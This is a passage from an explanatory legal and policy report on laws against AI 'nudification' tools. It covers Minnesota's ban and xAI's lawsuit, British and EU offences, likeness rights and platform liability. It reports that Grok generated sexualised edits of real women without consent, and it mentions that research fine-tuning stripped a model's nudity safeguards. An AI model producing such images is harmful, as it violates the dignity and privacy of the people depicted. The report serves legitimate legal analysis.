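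xAI also argued that the ban covers harmless pictures. Its example, quoted by News From The States, is an AI-generated image that Donald Trump posted of himself, the vice president, cabinet members and an unknown woman in bathing suits in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. The Next Web calls this reading contestable because of the skill exemption and Section 230. Those provisions affect who is liable, though, not which pictures count. The act borrows its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's criminal code, which lists the breast, buttocks, groin and inner thigh and doesn't distinguish men from women. A realistic edit that swaps a man's suit for swimming trunks could therefore fall within the words. So could the bikini edits that people requested from Grok, which many purpose-based bans would miss. The same broad definition makes the law useful against Grok and exposes it to xAI's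 challenge.

Two courts have ruled on whether to suspend the ban during the lawsuit, but neither has settled the free speech question. Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it on 31 July and again on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). He also found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

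On 2 October the federal appeals court in St Louis suspended the ban while xAI appeals (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026), so it is a poor guide to the eventual result. Earlier cases on deepfake laws have had mixed results. Fortune (2026) notes that a court blocked California's law on election deepfakes, while Minnesota's had so far survived a 2025 challenge by Musk's company.

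### Britain's offence and the problem of Grok

The British government announced its ban, aimed at dedicated apps, on 18 December 2025, a week before the Grok surge (IWF, *UK to ban deepfake AI 'nudification' apps* (2025)). On 14 January 2026, with Grok in the headlines, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister, told the House of Lords that the offence would not include general-purpose tools "not designed solely or principally" to make non-consensual images (*Social Media* (2026), a debate transcript republished by Parallel Parliament). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, said it was unclear whether the ban would cover "multi-purpose tools like Grok" (Andrews, *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK nonconsensual explicit deepfake ban*).

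Parliament passed a broader text than Lloyd described. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a person commits an offence by making, adapting, supplying or offering a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A thing can be a program, a file or a service. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that it was made, adapted, supplied or offered for that use. The text doesn't include the words "solely or principally". The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and directors who consented to the offence are liable along with the company. The offence came into force on 29 June 2026.

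The act also gives a supplier a defence, but the supplier must prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to stop people making such images without the subject's consent. A court that considers a tool's purpose may therefore also have to consider its safeguards. Hanson and Levitt wrote that the offence covers image generators whether or not the images are consensual, so a site that makes nudes of adult performers would also need this defence. It might check each customer's face against the photo.

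If the offence had applied in December 2025, a prosecutor could have argued that X's edit button, Grok's adult mode and Musk's bikini posts would lead a reasonable person to conclude that Grok was supplied partly for undressing people in images. The company could have answered that most of Grok's functions were unrelated, and cited Lloyd's statement. English courts sometimes consult a minister's words when a statute is ambiguous, but Lloyd spoke before the government had tabled the clause, so his statement might carry little weight. No court has yet decided whether the offence can cover a general system.

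Ministers didn't rely on the ban on dedicated tools to cover chatbots. On 14 April 2026 Sarah Jones, a Home Office minister, told MPs that the government would take a power to bring unregulated chatbots "such as Grok" under the Online Safety Act, which the regulator Ofcom enforces. Jones argued that regulation was more proportionate than criminal law and would apply to companies abroad, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). Parliament accepted this and dropped proposals to criminalise the developers of harmful chatbots (Figueiredo, 2026, in *UK plan to criminalize platform bosses over abusive images backed by lawmakers*). The power has no effect until ministers make regulations under it, and they promised only to report on progress by the end of the year.

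The parallel offence on child sexual abuse material raised the same difficulty over purpose, although no use of the output could be lawful. It covers things "made or adapted for use" in creating such images and also bans possessing those things. It was not yet in force in July 2026 (*Child sexual abuse image-generators*). Baroness Kidron, who had proposed an earlier version, complained that the government had narrowed it to files "deliberately and exclusively created" for abuse. She wanted online services to assess the risk that people would use them to make such material, but the Lords rejected her proposal on 2 March by 145 votes to 121 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

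### Bans on the act

Most American laws on intimate deepfakes don't need to define a tool because they punish people for making or sharing images. The vast majority of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues reviewed target individuals who create, request or distribute the material. But several state laws that criminalise creation don't make clear who counts as the "creator". When a user gets Grok to undress someone in a public reply, a court would probably start with the user, who chose the photo and the edit and knew their purpose. A legislature that wants to hold the company responsible too has to write that into the law.

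British law partly avoids the problem by making the request a crime as well. Since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to create a purported intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one (Richard Nelson LLP). Prosecutors don't have to show intent to cause harm, and the maximum penalty is an unlimited fine (BABL AI's *UK Government Introduces Crackdown on ‘Deepfakes’ Creation*). The offence mainly targets individuals, although Andrews describes it as a rule against AI services that offer the capability. The government added the separate tool offence to reach suppliers.

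These offences apply equally to someone who uses Grok, an undressing site or a model on a home computer. They are hard to enforce because police have to identify each user, who may be abroad and anonymous, and no police force could investigate the thousands of people who asked Grok for such edits on a single day in January. The offences probably deter people who use their own names, and they give victims a crime to report.

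The American rule on cloned voices in automated calls also targets the act, whichever program made the voice. The ruling that followed the fake Biden call treats an AI-generated voice as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on telephone calls, so a caller who uses one needs the recipient's prior consent. The rule suits mass calling, which leaves records with telephone companies. Steve Kramer, who ordered the Biden call, was fined $6 million, but for faking the caller ID, and a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges in New Hampshire. The rule does less to deter a fraudster who phones one mother in her daughter's voice, because that caller is already committing a more serious crime.

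### A right in one's own face and voice

A likeness right covers cases that the other two approaches miss, such as a fully clothed fake in which a doctor appears to recommend a diet pill. If she had a legal right over realistic copies of her face, she could act against whoever published it.

In June 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending copyright law so that anyone could demand the removal of realistic AI imitations of their body, face or voice shared without consent. Parody and satire would remain lawful. The government aimed for the change to take effect on 31 March 2026.

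The main US federal proposal is the NO FAKES Act, which senators reintroduced in April 2025 and which was still a bill in spring 2026. It would give people the right to control digital replicas of their voice and appearance, and allow suits against products "primarily designed" to make unauthorised replicas of specific people. A general editor would fall outside that wording, as it would under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, but the user who published the replica could still be liable.

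To enforce a likeness right, the victim has to discover the fake, identify whoever made or posted it, and pay a lawyer, usually after the picture has spread. An actor with an agent can manage this, but a schoolgirl usually can't, so the right works better against commercial copying than against photo undressing. A private person may get more help from a public prosecutor or a platform's duty to remove the image.

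### Four systems under the tool laws

The differences in wording matter most when each ban is applied to the same four products: a site that sells undressing, a general photo editor with weak filters, the same editor with strong filters, and an open-weight model that users have retrained to make nudes. Courts have not tested most of the answers below.

| Law | Undressing site | Editor, weak filters | Editor, strong filters | Altered open-weight model |
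|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota (suspended) | Covered | Covered | Probably covered when a filter fails | Probably only if someone offers it as an easy service |
| Britain's tool offence | Covered | Unclear | Probably not covered | Person who alters or supplies it is covered |
| Tennessee, 2025 | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Maker of the altered version is covered |
| Arkansas | Covered once used | Covered once used | Probably not covered | Unclear |

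Every law covers dedicated undressing sites, so the practical obstacle is finding the operator. General image editors are harder cases. Tennessee's law treats editors with strong and weak filters alike, because weak filters don't show that a company designed its product for abuse. Britain's defence and Arkansas's safeguards clause distinguish between them, which gives companies a reason to improve their filters.

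Minnesota's wording gives a company with strong filters little credit for them. The filter in the earlier example let through 300 abusive edits a day out of 600,000. If 1% of those involved Minnesota and each showed an intimate part, the maximum penalty would be

300 × 0.01 × $500,000 = $1.5 million a day

or almost $550 million a year, for a filter that catches 95% of abuse. The attorney general would be unlikely to seek the maximum, but a company can't plan around a prosecutor's restraint. It could reduce its exposure by blocking all edits of real people's clothing, which would also stop customers trying on coats.

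The word "adapts" in the British act helps it cover open-weight models. Someone who retrains Stable Diffusion to make nudes of real people commits the offence at that point, while the original developer, who supplied a general model, probably doesn't. The act also protects a site that only stores a model for a user, as long as it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. Minnesota's ban fits open models less well. Ding and colleagues read it as covering mainly apps and other interfaces, not the models behind them. A developer could also invoke the skill exemption, since setting up and retraining a model takes effort. It is unclear how much of that effort counts as controlling the output, especially once someone has written a step-by-step guide.

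### What copyright law did about video recorders

American courts have dealt before with tools that have both lawful and unlawful uses. Film companies sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorder to copy television broadcasts. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Sony was not liable for its customers' copying because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later. Any photo editor would easily pass that test, unlike a site that sells only undressing.

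In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a file-sharing company unrelated to Grok, holding that a company that distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable even if the product has lawful uses. Grokster had tried to attract former users of Napster, an earlier service that courts had shut down for infringement, and had made no attempt to filter out copyrighted files. The Court noted that the lack of a filter would not be enough to establish liability without other evidence of intent.

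In March 2026 the Court narrowed liability further in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were sharing music illegally, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. The Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement, meaning it either encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it isn't enough.

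Applied to undressing, these cases would amount to a test of the company's purpose. A company that advertised that its chatbot would undress strangers in photos would resemble Grokster, but one that neglected its filters without promoting this use would probably win in court, even after thousands of complaints.

The comparison has limits. Sony couldn't see what people recorded on the machines it sold, and Cox only carried data that others had made. A chatbot company receives each request and produces the picture on its own servers, so it looks more like a shop that makes copies for customers than a company that sells recorders. The harm is also different, since money can make up for a lost film sale far better than for a fake nude that has spread through a school.

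Legislators aren't bound by the Supreme Court's approach to copyright when they write a new offence, though the First Amendment still limits them. Congress wrote a different rule for copyright itself in 1998, when it banned tools for breaking digital locks on films and music. The ban covers a tool if its maker designed it primarily for breaking locks, if it has only limited commercial value for anything else, or if someone markets it for breaking locks. The second test would help against an undressing app whose developer adds a token outfit feature to claim another purpose. It would still leave out a real photo editor, which has plenty of other commercial value.

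### How narrow should the bans be?

The main argument for narrow bans is that they give legal certainty to developers of ordinary software, who can't predict which requests will get past their filters. Prison sentences make that certainty more important, because people should be able to tell when they are breaking a criminal law.

The other argument is about free expression. People use image generators for satire and art, and a company that faces huge penalties for each mistake will refuse far more than the law requires. xAI's record weakens its credibility on this point, but the argument doesn't depend on xAI. In the United States, a law that restricts speech because of its content usually has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. xAI doesn't dispute that Minnesota has an interest in curbing these images, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the ban is narrow enough, and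 the lack of an exception for consent or satire makes it vulnerable. Minnesota could fix much of the problem by adding a consent exception and a defence for companies that take reasonable precautions.

Broad bans may also push people towards worse products. *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), an article by the law firm CMS on plans to restrict children's use of chatbots, notes that when Character.AI barred minors in October 2025, they appeared to move to smaller and generally less safe services. But it also reports that critics say a ban based on a chatbot's primary purpose would miss general companion apps. Both problems exist for undressing, though the Grok surge suggests that many people who use an easy public feature won't look for a replacement.

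Critics argue that narrow bans leave out the systems most people have. In the Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones said that the British bill would prohibit models designed to make child abuse images but "remains silent on general-purpose models" that users can manipulate into producing the same images. Dame Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative MP, compared the government's approach to waiting for a plane to crash before considering its safety features. A ban based on a tool's purpose also gives operators a reason to disguise an undressing service as a fashion app.

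These objections are strong against a purpose test used alone, but they don't justify Minnesota's rule that any undressing image breaks the law. A company can fairly answer for neglecting precautions that its competitors take, which is different from answering for every failure. Deciding what counts as neglect is difficult. Lord Davies of Gower, a Conservative peer, asked what standard the risk assessments in Kidron's proposal would have to meet, whether there would be official guidance, and what would happen to a company whose assessment was superficial. The European Union's ban makes adequate safeguards part of the prohibition, so its regulators have to answer the same questions.

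## What does the European Union's ban require of general systems?

The EU ban covers both undressing sites and general photo editors, but it treats them differently. A company can still offer a general editor capable of undressing people if its safeguards reliably stop users from doing so without consent. Regulators will have to decide what counts as reliable, with some guidance from the legislators.

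### How the ban became law

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) started the campaign for a ban, according to Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026). They attached the ban to a bill that the European Commission proposed in 2025 to simplify the AI Act. Much of that bill delays or eases rules for other kinds of AI. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, the Irish MEP who steered the bill through Parliament, with leading the work. The Belgian digital minister, Vanessa Matz, backed what people called the "Grok amendment" in talks among the member states, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

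Parliament approved the bill on 16 June 2026, and the member states' governments followed on 29 June. The resulting law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The two institutions signed it on 8 July, giving companies 21 weeks to adapt before the ban began to apply on 2 December.

The regulation added two prohibitions to the list of banned practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that make child sexual abuse material, even if the child is invented. This second ban has exceptions only where national law provides a defence, as it may for police work or for testing a system's safeguards. The testing exception could help developers,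 since Creţu and colleagues had to test their filters with a harmless stand-in.

The maximum fine depends on the company's size. If T is its worldwide annual turnover, the limit for a large company is

max(€35 million, 0.07 × T)

so the percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million. For small and medium-sized firms the lower of the two amounts applies, as Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains. An undressing site with sales of €2 million a year would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000. That may not deter a profitable site, so an authority's power to take the product off the market probably matters more.

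### When a provider breaks the ban

A provider breaks the ban in either of two situations, which the law sets out in Article 5(1a) and explains in recital 12. Recitals are numbered explanations at the start of an EU law that help courts interpret it but don't create duties themselves. In symbols, the law bans a system if

I or (F and not S)

where I means that making the material is the system's intended purpose, F means that such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical modification, and S means that the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards.

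The part of the ban that covers intended purpose resembles the British and Tennessee laws. The AI Act judges a system's purpose partly by the provider's instructions and sales material, so an undressing site's own adverts can be evidence against it. A site that makes nudes of real people can stay lawful only if it reliably collects the pictured person's consent to the specific material and can prove that it did so. A promise from the uploader wouldn't be enough, nor would a recording in which someone agrees in general terms to have their voice copied.

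*Foreseeable and reproducible output.* After the winter of 2025-26, no company that offers photo editing could plausibly call undressing unforeseeable. "Reproducible" is harder to apply because the law sets no numerical threshold. One way to measure it is the number of attempts a user needs for a 95% chance of success, as Creţu and colleagues did. In late January, Reuters' reporters got a sexualised image from Grok on 67% of their requests, though some of those images wouldn't be explicit enough for the ban. At that rate, a user would need three attempts. At a 1% success rate, a user would need 299. Few people would try that often, but a service that receives 200,000 such requests a day would still produce 2,000 images. The law doesn't specify whether regulators should look at one user's chances or at the service's total.

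*Safeguards.* The European Parliament and Council gave examples of suitable measures in recital 12:

- cleaning the training data
- training the model to refuse
- designing safe prompts and controlling the output
- checking users' prompts while the system runs
- classifying and filtering content
- restricting how people may use the system
- detecting abuse
- letting people report material and then acting on the reports

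A company doesn't have to use all of these safeguards. It could change little in its training data if its other checks work well. Under the recital, the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing the technical capability itself. This is sensible, because experiments on filtering and erasure suggest that developers can't yet remove the ability to undress people without damaging ordinary editing.

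Under recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned output. Regulators can therefore compare a company with its competitors. In a January test by Reuters, Grok usually complied with requests that three rivals refused, which would have been strong evidence that its filters were below the standard. A company also needs records to demonstrate that its safeguards work, and xAI had no reliable way to count harmful images made in Grok's own app.

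The standard allows imperfect safeguards. Köver cites OpenAI's and Google's blocks on prompts for nudity as examples of the required protections, but notes that users can get around them. However, the binding text in Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, which sounds stricter than the recital's "sufficiently reduce". EU courts don't let a recital override an article, so a company that relies on the recital's wording is taking a risk.

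As well as blocking requests, the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that people report, including new ways around its filters. Refusing one phrase, as xAI did with "remove her clothes" in May 2025, wouldn't be enough, because the company would have to keep responding as users changed their wording.

Recital 12 makes an allowance for open releases. A correction has to be reasonable for the particular system, given how its developer released it. OpenAI can change ChatGPT for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can't change copies that people have already downloaded. The developer could still fix the next version or warn the sites that host the model.

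### Four systems under the EU ban

The ban gives clearer answers than most of the national and state tool laws for three of the four products compared earlier.

| System | Is the banned material its purpose? | Are its safeguards inadequate? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undressing site | Yes | Doesn't matter | Banned, unless it can prove consent |
| Editor, weak filters | No | Yes | Banned until the filters improve |
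| Editor, strong filters | No | No | Allowed, if the company corrects reported misuse |
| Altered open-weight model | Yes, if someone altered it for this | Doesn't matter | Banned if a business offers it as a working system; otherwise unclear |

The EU ban differs from Minnesota's law mainly in how it treats the strong editor. The filter in the earlier example let through 300 abusive edits a day. Minnesota could have fined the editor's owner up to $500,000 for each one that involved the state and showed an intimate part, or up to $1.5 million a day if 1% of them did. Under the EU ban, the owner would owe nothing if the filter matched the best available and the owner dealt with the failures it learned about. Köver adds that in a general system the ban applies only to the part that generates the forbidden material, so a company whose image editor fails the test could keep the rest of its chatbot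 running.

The ban may not cover everyone who shares altered open-weight models. Article 5 bans AI systems, and the AI Act distinguishes these from models, which need other components, such as a user interface, to become systems. Someone who uploads only a file of retrained parameters may therefore be sharing a model. The Act also defines placing a product on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, which may not include a hobbyist who gives a file away. The British offence covers anyone who makes or supplies a file for this use, so it avoids both problems. Shultz and colleagues recommend that the EU rules cover the misuse of open-weight models and the "gateway" pages that link to undressing tools.

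Whether the original developer is responsible for a modified model depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Li and colleagues partly undid a model's protection against nudity by training it on four photos of a dog. A hobbyist with a guide can do that at home, so a regulator could call the modification minor and hold the developer responsible. But the training changes the model's parameters, and a court could just as reasonably call that significant. An open-source licence wouldn't remove the question, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't cover the practices that Article 5 bans.

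### Which images count

Point (ba) covers only realistic depictions of sexually explicit activity or of intimate parts, which recital 12 describes as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. The ban excludes realistic pictures that leave these parts covered, as well as cartoonish or physically impossible ones. It therefore does not apply to an edit that puts a woman in an ordinary bikini, even though public anger over such edits did much to bring about the ban.

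Many of the Grok requests were for something more revealing than an ordinary bikini. A transparent bikini would expose intimate parts, and a string of dental floss, which one man requested for the student Maddie, would leave the buttocks bare. But more than half of the requests that Fontana and colleagues confirmed were for sexualised outfits, and most such pictures would probably be lawful under the ban. A similar gap may affect children, because the directive that defines child sexual abuse material requires sexually explicit conduct, or a depiction of sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. A picture that adds a bikini to a schoolgirl's photo may not qualify.

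If the ban had applied in January 2026, the strongest case against xAI would have concerned Grok's standalone app and website, where journalists were still getting photorealistic nudes of real people mid-month. Grok's public replies on X caused more of the outrage, but Grok refused to show full nudity there.

The European Parliament and Council seem to have chosen the narrow definition deliberately. They name virtual try-on services as an example of what should stay lawful, and a rule against every bikini edit would also cover a shop that shows customers in its swimwear. A rule based on consent could have separated the shop's edits from abusive ones, but the shop would then have to check that each customer had uploaded her own photo. Minnesota took the opposite approach, which has exposed its law to xAI's challenge.

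Several other details affect what general systems may do:

- A likeness doesn't have to be exact. It is enough to show the person's face, voice or body in a credible way, so the small errors that image models make in faces are no defence.
- Putting someone's face into a pornographic video breaks the ban, even though the body belongs to someone else.
- Changing the background of an existing nude or adding a text heading doesn't break it, because neither makes the picture more revealing. A man who adds a cruel caption to a real nude of his former partner would have to answer under other laws.
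- Audio counts. A speech service that will make a cloned voice perform a sex scene without the speaker's specific consent could break the ban, even if the speaker had agreed to the cloning.

Outside sexual material, the ban doesn't cover face swapping or voice cloning. It would not have applied to the fake Biden call, the phone call to Sharon Brightwell or a fully clothed fake of a doctor selling diet pills. EU law deals with such fakes mainly through labelling. According to Jarovsky, since 2 December 2026 providers have had to put machine-detectable marks on the output of generative systems, including systems that were on the market before August, or face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The marks may help a platform identify a fake, but the requirement gives the doctor no right to stop one.

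### Are private users covered?

The ban doesn't cover everyone who uses such systems, although the European Commission announced on 2 December that they cannot be "used in the EU". It restricts use only by a deployer who uses the system to make the banned material, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out anyone using AI "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". A boy who undresses a photo of a classmate on his phone probably isn't a deployer, so the ban would apply to the company that supplied the tool but not to him.

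The Commission has taken a similar view of the AI Act's labelling rules. According to heise online's *AI Transparency*, draft guidelines in May 2026 kept purely personal activity exempt, such as sending an AI-made Christmas card. Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act* explains that this exemption covers only deployers, so a provider can't rely on its customers' private use to avoid its own duties. Both sources concern labelling rather than Article 5, but the two sets of rules use the same definition of a deployer.

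Some users would still count as deployers. Someone who makes nudes of strangers for paying customers is acting commercially, even with an ordinary chatbot, and Recital 12 specifically includes deployers who get around safeguards. People who asked Grok to undress women in public replies are a harder case. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice held that a similar exemption in data protection law didn't cover publishing details about people on the open internet. If the court took the same approach here, a public request on X might not be purely personal.

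For most individuals, the relevant rules are national criminal laws. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise publishing sexually explicit deepfakes without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. They have until June 2027 to comply. The directive doesn't require them to punish someone who makes such an image and keeps it private.

### Who enforces the ban

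The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, is solely responsible for enforcing the rules on most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The same applies to AI built into the very large platforms and search engines that the EU has designated. National authorities handle most of the rest. The amended law makes the AI Office the enforcer for the best-known chatbots, although Köver describes the national authorities as the enforcers of Article 5 and the AI Office as a coordinator.

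| System | Who supervises the provider |
|---|---|
| Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini | AI Office |
| An AI feature inside Instagram or X | AI Office |
| A small editing app that uses another company's model | National authority |
| An undressing site that runs Stable Diffusion | National authority |

The AI Office can inspect a company's premises, bring in outside experts and order the company to give it access to its system. It can accept binding promises instead of issuing a fine, which would suit a company willing to improve its filters. If a company ignores an order, the Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, that is up to about €1.4 million a day.

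The AI Office's position is weaker when a chatbot is part of a large platform. Assessment of such a system starts with the platform's own risk assessment and audits under the Digital Services Act. Information that officials collect under the AI Act or the Digital Services Act can be used in a case under the other law only if the company agrees, so the AI Office wouldn't automatically have access to evidence from the Commission's separate Digital Services Act case against X. Under the European Parliament and Council's text, a national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act, but may wait up to four months to learn whether it will.

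Anyone can complain to the responsible authority, and the European Commission says that people can also enforce the bans directly in court. Suing an anonymous site abroad is rarely practical, so victims are likely to need a national authority's help.

A week before the ban applied, 81 MEPs wrote to the Commission about the lack of a proper enforcement framework in Belgium, Austria and Croatia. The Greens, who started the letter, said in a press release (Grüne, 2026) that Austria had still not named an authority, although the deadline was 2 August 2025. Belgium plans to make its telecoms regulator responsible for enforcement and has set aside money for it, but The Brussels Times reports that parliament had not yet approved the necessary law and had no date for a vote. Germany is further ahead. Its Federal Network Agency took on the role in the summer and has received more than 40 new posts,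 according to a report that Köver cites.

The gap in those three countries doesn't affect Grok or ChatGPT, since the AI Office supervises them everywhere in the EU. It mostly helps dedicated undressing sites and small apps, which are the easiest products to identify as illegal. The MEPs wanted the Commission to look for such tools instead of waiting for complaints, and to take legal action against countries without an authority. They also asked for lasting funds for enforcement and victim support in the EU's 2028-2034 budget. The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026) reports that Roberta Metsola, Parliament's president, had urged governments in October to enforce the ban.

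Even full enforcement would leave existing images online. Shultz and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act, EU data protection law and the new regulation set no fixed deadline for removing them, whereas the United States and Britain now require removal within 48 hours.

### Objections and replies

During negotiations over the law, AlgorithmWatch, a German group that studies automated decision-making, warned against making developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse by others. According to Köver, it argued that this would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that dominate it. Köver writes that the final rules take this concern into account, because anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result, which counts as a new system.

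That answers the objection for people who build undressing tools from open models, but only partly for the developers of those models, who still have to predict whether a regulator will regard an easy modification as significant. A large company can pay lawyers to advise on that, while a university group may decide not to release its model. However, complete immunity would reward a company for releasing a model it knows people can turn into an undressing tool within minutes. The allowance in recital 12 is a reasonable compromise, though it would help small developers more if regulators published examples.

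Another objection is that the legislators rushed. They added the ban to a bill about other matters, and the Commission published its draft guidelines only on the day the ban began to apply, so companies had to choose their safeguards without them. But the text seems carefully considered. It deals with consent, with medical images of patients who can't give it, and with edits that leave a nude no more revealing than before. Minnesota's shorter law addresses none of these. Waiting another year for better drafting would also have left victims without the ban while undressing sites were drawing millions of visits a month. The AI Act requires regular review of the list of banned practices, so legislators can return to the bikini question.

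The most serious objection is that words such as "reasonable", "adequate" and "significant" leave companies unsure exactly what to do. A precise rule, such as a minimum catch rate for filters, would be easier to follow, but it would soon go out of date, and a company could meet it by testing only on easy prompts. Flexible standards are also easier to defend under the EU ban, where the usual penalty is a fine on a company, than under the British offence, which can lead to prison.

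Uncertainty still hurts lawful users, because a cautious company may block swimwear try-ons that the law expressly allows. The Commission's draft guidelines, open for public comment until 8 January 2027, are meant to explain how the two bans apply. They will complement the guidelines on the older prohibitions, which aren't binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines prohibited artificial intelligence AI practices defined AI Act*. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, and a case on undressing may take years to reach it. In the meantime, the safest course for a company is to find out what its strictest competitors block, match it, and keep records that show its filters work.

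## Who is responsible for an image that a user requests and a platform makes?

The EU ban governs whether a company may offer an image system, but not who is responsible for a particular image. When Grok posted an undressed image of a woman under her own post, a stranger had chosen her photo and typed the request, xAI's model had generated the image, and X had shown it to everyone reading the thread. Regulators, prosecutors and victims have since pursued different people and companies in that chain, under laws based on different ideas of who did what.

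### Users, companies or both

X put the responsibility on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes a statement from X's Safety account that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. Musk had said the same. There is a reasonable case for this, since the user picks the target, knows whether she agreed, and is the only person involved who wants that particular picture. Some of X's supporters compared blaming Grok to blaming a pen for what someone wrote with it.

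The comparison with uploading is weak, though, because an uploaded picture exists whatever X does, while a picture requested from Grok exists only if Grok makes it. Unlike a pen, Grok can refuse. X also didn't apply its own rule consistently, since it told the student Maddie that one of the men who had asked Grok to undress her had broken no rules.

Critics answer that the company made and published the image itself. Lawyers for Ashley St. Clair, a writer and mother of one of Musk's children, made this argument when she sued xAI in January 2026. On this view, Grok's reply is like a drawing that a newspaper prints at a reader's suggestion, and the newspaper is clearly responsible for printing it. But an editor looks at each drawing before printing it, while nobody looked at Grok's images before they were published. Holding the company to an editor's standard would make it liable every time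 its filters failed, however good they were. Minnesota's law comes close to doing this.

Another view is that responsibility should be divided among the user, the model's developer, the platform and distributors such as app stores, according to what each could foresee and prevent. In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi applied a version of this idea to accident law, arguing that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. Ding and colleagues' list of 11 supporting technologies suits this approach because it shows how many companies could interrupt the abuse. Under the EU ban, it also matters whether the output was foreseeable and the safeguards were adequate.

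An older test of carelessness helps to make this precise. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that broke loose and sank, reasoned that a party is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. On an ordinary photo editor, the example filter that catches 95% of abuse blocks about two lawful edits for every abusive one. Leaving aside the small cost of running it, the filter is worth having if an abusive image does more than about twice the harm of a wrongful refusal, which hardly anyone would dispute. The case was stronger still for Grok in early January, when nearly all the edits that such a filter blocked would have been abusive.

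Responsibility also depends on foresight. xAI had already blocked "remove her clothes" in May 2025, so it had good reason to expect the December requests. An app store knew less and could only remove the whole app.

How much money a victim can collect may depend more on whether the law makes the user and the company jointly liable than on how a jury divides the blame. Suppose a jury sets her losses at $200,000 and assigns 60% of the blame to the user and 40% to the company. Where each pays only its own share, the company owes $80,000, and she cannot collect the other $120,000 if the user is anonymous or broke. Where they are jointly liable, she can collect the full $200,000 from the company, which may then try to recover the user's share.

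### Why the line between host and publisher blurs

Older law distinguishes a newspaper, which chooses what it prints, from a bookshop or telephone company, which passes on other people's words. Early internet services didn't fit either description. In 1991 a New York court treated CompuServe like a bookshop because the company did not review what appeared on its forums. In 1995 another treated Prodigy as a publisher because the company moderated its message boards. A service could therefore increase its liability by trying to remove abuse. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, and other places passed their own protections for hosts.

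These protections assume that someone other than the platform supplied the material. The EU's Digital Services Act protects a service that hosts information "provided by a recipient of the service" (a user) if it removes illegal material promptly once it knows about it. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* takes the same approach in its offence on tools for making child abuse images. A service that stores such a tool has a defence only if a user provided the file, and a network that carries one has a defence only if it does not select or modify the file.

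A Grok reply mixes these roles. The woman supplied the original photo, the user asked for the change, and the model generated the body. X then provided the audience, which CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes was much wider than a standalone chatbot would have had. X is the host of the finished picture, but that description leaves out how the picture was made.

Under Britain's Online Safety Act, a platform's responsibility for an image can depend on who can see it, even when the same model made it on the same company's computers. According to Ofcom (2026), the act doesn't cover a chatbot if people can talk only to the chatbot, it doesn't search the web and it can't make pornography. The act's duties on illegal content therefore don't cover a picture that someone makes in Grok's own app without a web search, unless other users can see it, but they do cover the identical picture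 in a public reply on X. Ministers could remove this difference with their new power over chatbots, which, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), covers any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, wholly or in part.

### Section 230 and "another" provider

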